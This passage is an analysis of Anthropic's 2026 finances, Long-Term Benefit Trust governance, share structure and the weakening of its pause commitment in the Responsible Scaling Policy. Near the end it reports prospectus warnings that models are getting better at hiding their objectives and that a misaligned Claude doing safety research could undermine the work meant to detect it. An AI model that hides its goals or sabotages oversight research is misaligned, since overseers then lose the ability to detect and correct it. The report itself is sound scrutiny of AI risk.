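Staff costs are harder to separate. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, but would have made an operating profit of $1.6 billion without stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Those two items therefore cost about $2.3 billion. That figure excludes cash salaries.

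### How a higher share price became a $42 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, about nine times its revenue. Only $8.06 billion of this was an operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded its revenue. About $34 billion was an accounting charge on financing that could later turn into shares, mainly convertible notes.

Anthropic records a convertible note as a liability because it starts as a loan. But a lender who can exchange the note for shares at a fixed price holds something worth at least as much as those shares. Cape Fear Advisors explains that Anthropic carries its notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for, and deducts any increase from its earnings. When its share price rises, Anthropic therefore owes more on paper and reports a loss.

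For example, a $100 million note convertible at $20.93, the price of the cheapest Series G shares, would convert into 4.78 million shares regardless of their value. The simplest estimate of the note's fair value is the value of those shares.

| Share price | Value of the note | Loss since the previous price |
|---|---|---|
| $20.93 (conversion price) | $100 million | |
| $140.97 (Series F) | $674 million | $574 million |
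| $259.14 (Series G) | $1,238 million | $565 million |

Anthropic would report a non-cash loss of $565 million on this note for the period between Series F and Series G. Part of that loss would probably fall in 2025 and part in 2026, since investors had agreed on the Series G price by the first week of January.

When the lender converts, the $1,238 million liability disappears and shareholders' equity rises by the same amount. The earlier losses stay in the accounts. Other shareholders bear the real cost, because the lender gets shares worth $1.24 billion for $100 million. But they accepted those terms when Anthropic issued the note, and the loss is this large mostly because the company has done well since.

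Unlike this example, actual valuations can include a discount like the one Amazon applied, or an extra amount for the lender's right to wait before converting.

### The $80.7 billion loss of early 2026

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. A charge on convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. During those six months the share price rose from $259.14 in Series G to $589.01 in Series H.

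Amazon's notes account for most of the $72.4 billion charge. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's remaining notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, or 184 million before the 10-for-1 split. A rise of about $330 per share on 184 million shares comes to $61 billion. The rest would come from other instruments and from any increase up to the Series G price that Anthropic had not already booked in 2025.

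The third quarter allows a closer check. Anthropic carried Amazon's notes at $130.5 billion in the autumn, or about $70.91 a share. At the split-adjusted Series H price of $58.90, they would have been worth $108.4 billion. The $22.1 billion difference is very close to the $21.9 billion charge that Sacra reports for the quarter.

Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half loss, saying the notes were "de facto converted". That is nearly right, since nobody would ask for $6.2 billion in cash instead of shares worth more than $100 billion. But Amazon can't convert all the notes at once, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12% and it has chosen not to waive the cap. Notes covering about 1.55 billion shares remained outstanding after the listing. For every dollar Anthropic's share price rises, those notes add about $1.5 billion to its reported loss. If the price falls, Anthropic will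 report a gain on them.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and lost $20.92 billion on its operations, but its overall loss was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference between the two losses to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments.

### Operating losses and cash flow

The table separates Anthropic's operating costs from the charge on its notes. Other operating costs are the total minus compute.

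| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | $5.3 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Charge on notes and similar instruments | About $34 billion | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
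| Net loss | $42 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The operating loss and the charge account for all but about $7.6 billion of the net loss for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's operations brought in cash during those months, so most of the remainder was probably another non-cash item.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which implies a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. The company blamed its return to a loss in the third quarter mainly on the short-term compute, which adds to the cash it needs, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

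Operating cash flow, the cash received from customers minus the cash spent on running costs, was positive for the first time in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, compared with negative $1.5 billion a year earlier. By the end of September it had reached $6.6 billion for the year. Cash flow was better than the operating result partly because stock-based pay and the donation charges count as expenses but use no cash. Operating cash flow also excludes spending on equipment.

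### Did Anthropic need the money?

Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic had "spent very little money", since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) puts cash lower, at $112.4 billion. The higher figure may include investments that the lower one leaves out.

The higher figure fits the other accounts better. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. Series G and Series H brought in about $95 billion, Google and Amazon bought another $15 billion of Series G stock in separate deals, and operations added $3.9 billion by June. If none of these sums overlap, the total is about $134 billion, and equipment purchases could explain the small shortfall. Spending of $10 billion since the company was founded is also plausible, because its operating losses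 from 2024 to June 2026 were about $11.7 billion and some of that was stock-based pay.

But the $131 billion is a poor guide to Anthropic's finances in February, because at least two-thirds of the $141 billion arrived in 2026. Before Series G, Anthropic had $20.3 billion and had just reported an operating loss of $8.06 billion for the year. Its savings would have covered about two and a half years of losses at that rate, or much less if it expanded as planned and revenue did not keep up.

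Revenue grew so quickly that Anthropic could probably have paid its running costs in the first half of 2026 without the Series G money. The better case for the round is that it allowed Anthropic to sign much larger contracts. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay in a bad year, and some of Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow to build. With only $20 billion in the bank, Anthropic would have been a much riskier customer. No one at Anthropic has given this as the reason for the round, but it fits what the company did next.

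Borrowing the money would have been expensive. Rijo reports that Broadcom's notes, which cover Anthropic's chip rent, carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.56 billion after five years. Series G investors receive no interest, and Anthropic owes them nothing unless someone buys the company or it closes down.

### How much compute has Anthropic ordered?

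The published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. They appeared within six weeks of each other and include different things.

Reuters published the first total in September, from a draft of the prospectus. It counted at least $518 billion in contracts with six partners over a decade, and about 80% of this was non-cancellable or owed regardless of usage. The first public version of the prospectus, in October, left the totals blank, so reporters had to add up the contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion, and Kahn put cloud computing alone at $475 billion or more. Anthropic published its own total in November.

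| Date (2026) | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | $518 billion | Six partners, from a draft prospectus |
| October 26 | $417 billion | Future compute and infrastructure leases |
| October 26 | $475 billion | Cloud computing contracts |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| October 28 | About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all compute commitments |
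| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total for purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

The $417 billion and $475 billion figures probably cover different parts of the same total. Their sum, $892 billion, is very close to the total Anthropic published a week later. This may be a coincidence, since Kahn's figure for cloud contracts and chip leases combined was much lower.

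Some of the growth since September was real. The maximum for computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion between the draft and the public filing, and the minimums for Google and Microsoft rose by a combined $26 billion or so by the time of the listing. Together, these increases explain only about $62 billion of the $377 billion increase from the September figure to the first November one. Most of the rest must be leases and contracts that the six-partner total left out. Choices about what to include can move a total by more than $100 billion. For example, Zinner notes that its October table of commitments excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031.

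The November total is the most complete, but Anthropic may not pay all of it. About $213.8 billion of the original $895.4 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or came with a right to cancel. The payments stretch to 2045. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

The $30 billion from Series G would have paid for four years of compute at the 2025 rate, but it would cover only about five months of the payments due in the year starting in October 2026. SpaceXAI alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all its capacity.

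### What happens if demand falls short?

Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require minimum payments. It can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, although it can drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Its customers can leave much more easily. If revenue fell because they left, the fixed costs that improved Anthropic's results while revenue was rising would make them worse.

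On a rough calculation from the published figures, if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion. Its compute commitments for that period are $451.6 billion, and other operating costs at the third-quarter rate would add about $130 billion, leaving it roughly $294 billion short. By Zinner's account, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing, which with the $131 billion it already held makes about $250 billion. That is less than the shortfall, but some of its costs are non-cash and it could get out of some of the contracts, so it could perhaps survive four years without growth. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the shortfall would be nearly $440 billion, and Anthropic would have to renegotiate or raise much more money.

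Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its prospectus, writing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow. Amodei responded to the danger at the same event in December 2025, saying the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means he would expect revenue to exceed it about nine times in ten.

Anthropic has also kept some room to cut back. Either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Where Anthropic leases chips for its own dedicated sites, it secures data-centre space early but waits to order the chips until it is surer how many it needs.

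These are sensible precautions, but outsiders can't check the scenario without Anthropic's internal forecasts. Amodei also described it before the company signed several of its largest contracts, including the Broadcom lease. Even if the forecast is sound, a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall below the level Anthropic has planned for is a serious risk when it has committed to spend $900 billion.

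## How much control did the investors get?

Series G investors got very little control over Anthropic. They and earlier buyers of preferred stock could together elect one director, but they lost that right when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The founders and a small group of outside trustees choose the directors, who by law may give up profit for the public's benefit.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

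Directors of an ordinary Delaware company answer to the stockholders, but Anthropic's directors have to balance the stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. They could therefore hold back a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, even if most investors objected.

Outsiders can do little if the directors neglect this duty. The public benefit form permits directors to consider outsiders' interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic noted in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 account of how it governs itself.

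Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the Series G valuation, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $7.6 billion. Even GIC, which later built its stake to about 1%, would have needed other stockholders to join it. Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough. But a court will normally uphold the board's decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

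Delaware also requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Anthropic (2026) went further with a Public Benefit Report, which it plans to publish every year with a closing commentary from the trustees. The report is a self-assessment, in which Anthropic judged its progress by its own definition of success.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

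Anthropic's founders thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because stockholders would still choose the directors. So they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The idea first appeared in Anthropic's 2021 Series A investment documents as the Long-Term Benefit Committee. Anthropic redesigned it over the next two years and, when Series C closed in 2023, amended its charter to create Class T stock, which exists to elect directors. The trust holds all of this stock.

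Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated aim, which is the same as Anthropic's, rather than manage property for named beneficiaries as most trustees do. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic can go to court to enforce its terms, and so can groups of stockholders that have owned enough of the company for long enough. Members of the public can't enforce the terms, although the trust exists for their benefit.

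Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information, though it may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It also gets advance notice of some major steps, but this does not give it a veto over them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), lists transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else among these steps. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but loops's reading of the charter suggests that it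 would have to do so through the directors it elects.

### The board when Series G closed

The trust was meant to gain board seats in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on time or on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to have its majority within four years of Series C. One milestone in an early version of the charter was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from the website AI Lab Watch. Anthropic raised more than twice that in Series F alone, so the trust may have gained the right to a majority before Series G.

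Zinner, citing Anthropic's charter, dates the trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026. That date fits the round, because Anthropic had to amend its charter to create the Series G shares, and Forge's second entry for them is dated February 12. An amendment made for the round probably also enlarged the board from five seats to seven and gave the trust the right to elect four directors. As late as October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, described the trust's majority as still to come. This was out of date about the trust's rights but close to the truth about who was actually on the board.

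When Anthropic announced the round on February 12, the trust had chosen only two of the company's five directors: Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

| Date (2026) | Event | Directors chosen by the trust | Other directors |
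|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Anthropic announces Series G | 2 | 3 |
| February 13 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins | 3 | 3 |
| April | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, joins | 4 | 3 |
| May | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |
| October 7 | His seat is still vacant | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell. loops infers it because every other seat belonged to someone else.

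The trust first had a majority on the board in April 2026, two months after the round, and lost it within about seven weeks when a seat became vacant. The charter then in force gave the chief executive a second vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest, so from May until at least early October the Amodeis and Razavi could have outvoted the trust's three directors.

### What Series G holders could vote on

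Anthropic created Razavi's board seat in 2023 for Series C and later investors to fill. Series G buyers with voting stock joined that group, but Razavi already held the seat, and the new investors did not get one of their own. Delaware law also gives holders of a series a separate vote on charter changes that single out their shares for worse treatment.

Earlier charters gave the investors' director some power to block decisions. Certain matters needed either that director's approval or the votes of 61% of the serving directors, which meant four votes on a full board of five, or five votes on a full board of seven. The trust's directors could not have reached either number alone, so they would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

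This clause had been removed by September 2026, but loops does not give the date, so the clause may not have applied when Series G closed. In a separate investors' rights agreement, Anthropic listed the matters the clause covered. Such agreements often cover borrowing, changes to the main business, and hiring and dismissing executives.

Under the September charter, Razavi's remaining special power applied to some issues of new stock, such as employee option plans. If she did not approve an issue, existing preferred holders could be protected against dilution, usually by getting more common shares when they converted their preferred stock.

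Investors could also help change the trust itself. An early charter allowed changes to the trust's stock without the trustees' consent if holders of 85% of the voting stock agreed, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Without that 85%, a change needed approval from holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Series G investors belonged to the last group, but they owned less than 9% of the company and could not have forced a change on the founders.

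The founders had no extra votes in February either. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra voting power for the first time with the IPO. When the Series G investors bought in, outside shareholders might therefore still have influenced the company if enough of them agreed. The new investors had little chance of negotiating for more control, because demand for the shares was so strong and a buyer of 1% of a company rarely gets a board seat.

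### Five kinds of share at the listing

Anthropic had five classes of common stock when it listed, and the public could buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's amended prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
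| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with no general vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose first members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

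This structure has no preferred stock, so Series G investors must have ended up with Class A or Class N shares. They lost their liquidation preference and the separate vote that had put Razavi on the board.

Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, whose votes adjust so that it always has 50.1% of the total. Public investors therefore can't elect any director without the founders' agreement. An investor with 1% of Anthropic's stock, all of it Class A, has roughly 0.7% of the general vote, which is above 0.5% only because Amazon, Google and other partners have no votes.

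Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares he owns, and his control shrinks if he sells enough of them. The Class F share carries no economic rights, and its 50.1% does not depend on how much Anthropic stock the founders keep. The trust is more like the family behind the New York Times, which elects most of the paper's directors through a separate class of stock. Unlike the family, which has money invested in the newspaper, Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have none in Anthropic.

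Dario Amodei can also vote the Anthropic shares owned by two charities, under two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the documents published with the prospectus. Employees who leave to work for a rival lose their Class E stock, which is an unusual condition.

The founders' extra votes are temporary. Once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the change.

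### Who could delay a profitable model?

Anthropic might finish a model that would bring in billions of dollars but had raised doubts in safety tests. The founders would probably win most disputes over whether to delay its release, as long as employees supported them. Investors would win only if the founders or the trustees sided with them.

Anthropic's executives would make the first decision, and it is not clear when they would have to take it to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen an explicit requirement for them to do so. OpenAI has a clearer rule. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's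 own safety standards.

If investors wanted to release the model and both the founders and the trustees wanted to wait, the investors would lose. They could not change the board, and a lawsuit would probably fail because the law allows directors to put safety before profit. Even without votes, they could still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which is a serious threat to a company with about $900 billion of commitments.

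The outcome of a dispute between the trustees and the founders is harder to predict. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can replace directors until they have four who want one, and those four can instruct or dismiss the chief executive. These powers are formally enough to force a delay, but in practice that depends on the trust having filled all its seats. Zinner also notes that one of the four needs an additional approval. If the founders or their allies could withhold it, the trust would be sure of only three of the seven directors.

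The founders could then try to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that they can do this together with the employees. Employee support helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI within days after the board dismissed him in November 2023, when nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees have formal votes as well as the option of leaving. But employees who joined because they worry about AI might side with the trustees, especially if the test results were bad.

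The founders might also want to delay the model when the trust's directors wanted to release it. Those directors could appoint a chief executive who would release it, though the founders could again appeal to the employees. This seems the least likely case, because the trustees would have to explain why an independent body set up to protect the public was less cautious than the people running the company.

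If the founders and trustees agreed to release the model, nobody else could block the release by voting. Regulators might intervene, or a stockholder might sue, but the people most exposed to a dangerous model would have no say through Anthropic's own institutions.

### Can the trust be overruled too easily?

Critics raised this question soon after Anthropic described the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another AI Lab Watch article, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

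Anthropic had explained the override in 2023, when it called the trust an experiment and argued that a company rarely gets something like this right the first time. It therefore allowed very large majorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust's power grew, because by then there would be less need for changes and more at stake.

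Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the override is the best part of the design. Their paper compares Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

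Fried expects trustees who know that investors can remove them to back down before a conflict goes that far. Anthropic's critics would agree with the prediction but see it as the problem. Trustees who back down under pressure can still be useful if the trust is there to nudge the company towards caution, but not if it is there to stop a dangerous release that would make investors a great deal of money. Fried also concedes that nobody has tested the arrangement, and that needing the trust's agreement can slow down a fast-moving business.

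The paper appeared in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for the founders' and employees' shares. If Mowshowitz is right about those plans, the people most likely to overrule the trust are now the founders and employees. Fried argued that an override protects investors, but that argument is weaker when insiders control the override.

### The trustees' expertise and independence

Mowshowitz also wrote that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in October 2026 were the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None made a career in AI safety research. The first trustees included an AI safety specialist, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment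 Research Center. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, lists AI safety as one of four fields the trust should cover, alongside national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Stubbs joined, Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence even when it went against prevailing opinion, which is a useful quality in a trustee. Trustees don't have to evaluate models themselves, but they do have to recognise when directors or executives are giving them a bad technical argument, and having at least one specialist among them would make that easier.

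The trustees' independence is also open to question. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason not to annoy the founders. The board's nominating committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees, includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for such committees, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier calling the choice of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

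### Founders' power and years of secrecy

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reported that Class A stockholders might have little practical influence. Anthropic defended this in its draft prospectus by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but founders with extra votes usually say this, and stockholders can't replace them if it stops being true. However, the arrangement protects the founders' votes more than their jobs, because a board majority chosen by the trust could still dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

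Anthropic took more than three years to address the complaint about secrecy, which was the easiest to answer. On October 7, loops was still urging the company to publish the trust agreement. The Wall Street Journal made a similar criticism two weeks later, after Anthropic had begun presenting its business to potential investors. Anthropic published the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and the investors' rights agreement with its prospectus on October 26. The lead investors in Series G had probably seen the main terms before they invested, but the public had been relying on Anthropic's own summary since 2023.

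## Did commercial pressure change Anthropic's safety commitments?

Anthropic weakened its main safety commitment on February 24, 2026, twelve days after it announced Series G. The investors had too few votes to order the change, and Anthropic did not mention them when it explained it. But a company that must keep growing to pay its bills may avoid expensive safety precautions even if no one tells it to.

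In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that commercial success makes AI safer. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful developer that does well pushes others to copy its practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He argues that this works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, the $30 billion served safety as well as the business.

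In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives, so the industry should not be left to police itself. After the February revision, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers expected some effort from Anthropic but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

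### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability, such as real help with making biological weapons, and matched each level with safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment.

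Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise with narrower ones.

| | Earlier versions (2023 to 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Anthropic meets the standard whatever its rivals do | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
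| Risk reports | A forerunner in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until it has contained the risk too.

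Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive. The first promise may seldom apply, since Amodei wrote in November that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, and the first of these kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic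 also wrote in the policy that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral pauses made no sense while competitors raced ahead, and that the company had to stay relevant to influence safety standards.

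Competition and weak regulation are enough to explain the change, but they don't rule out commercial pressure. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, but by 2026 it had much more to lose from a pause. It acknowledged that its existing safeguards had come at a reasonable cost to the company and that later ones might not. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones carry on, had not yet arisen, which means Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had become a heavy burden.

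There is very little evidence that investors caused the revision. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) mentions the $30 billion alongside the change but identifies no link beyond timing. Anthropic published the new policy together with a safety roadmap and its first full risk report, which must have taken much longer than twelve days to prepare. That work may have overlapped with the negotiations in January, so an investor could have raised the subject. But the board approves changes to the policy, and preferred stockholders had elected only one of its six directors at the time.

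### The dispute with the Pentagon

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the funding round, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

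Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute put more than government sales at risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases, choose not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. It said the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

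This is the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic will always put revenue first. If any investors wanted it to give in, they did not succeed. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially by appealing to recruits and to customers who distrust the government, but the company could hardly have counted on those benefits outweighing a ban across the federal government.

Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic much for its public benefit status or its dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock, and cited the Pentagon dispute as a reason to take that status seriously. Yet Series H investors paid more than twice the Series G price in May, while the dispute was unresolved. Revenue was growing so fast by then that any discount would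 be hard to see.

The case is weaker evidence about the February revision than it may appear. Anthropic was refusing particular uses of its existing models, and it could keep improving them and selling them to everyone else. A pause in training would have affected its entire business.

### Staff who left

Two researchers resigned publicly over AI risks in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February, the month of the round, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, left on September 8 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

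Coxon's account is more directly relevant to commercial pressure. He told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. That supports the critics' view that good intentions are not enough, but he blamed the race between developers rather than shareholders. He had joined Anthropic only that year, so he was poorly placed to compare the company before and after Series G.

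Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and stayed in his job. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he considered the risk from current models low. At least in this case, a senior employee spoke openly about a safety problem with the share sale only weeks away.

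### What Anthropic told public investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and added that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. State of AI was only partly right in predicting that Anthropic would avoid Hubinger's language in the prospectus and describe catastrophe as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability.

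Some of Anthropic's warnings concern its own safety work. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

Mowshowitz still found the document too reassuring. In his reading, Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The main cost figures reported from the prospectus don't separate safety research from other research, so they don't show whether he is right about the spending. Amodei wrote in September that "a substantial fraction" of Anthropic's efforts went to studying, addressing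 and publicising risks, but that doesn't show how much the company spent on them.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to do very little on its own to slow down. The company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of employees, but other steps would have to apply across the industry. He also reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without this. If he is right, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on a process that Amodei had written in September must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

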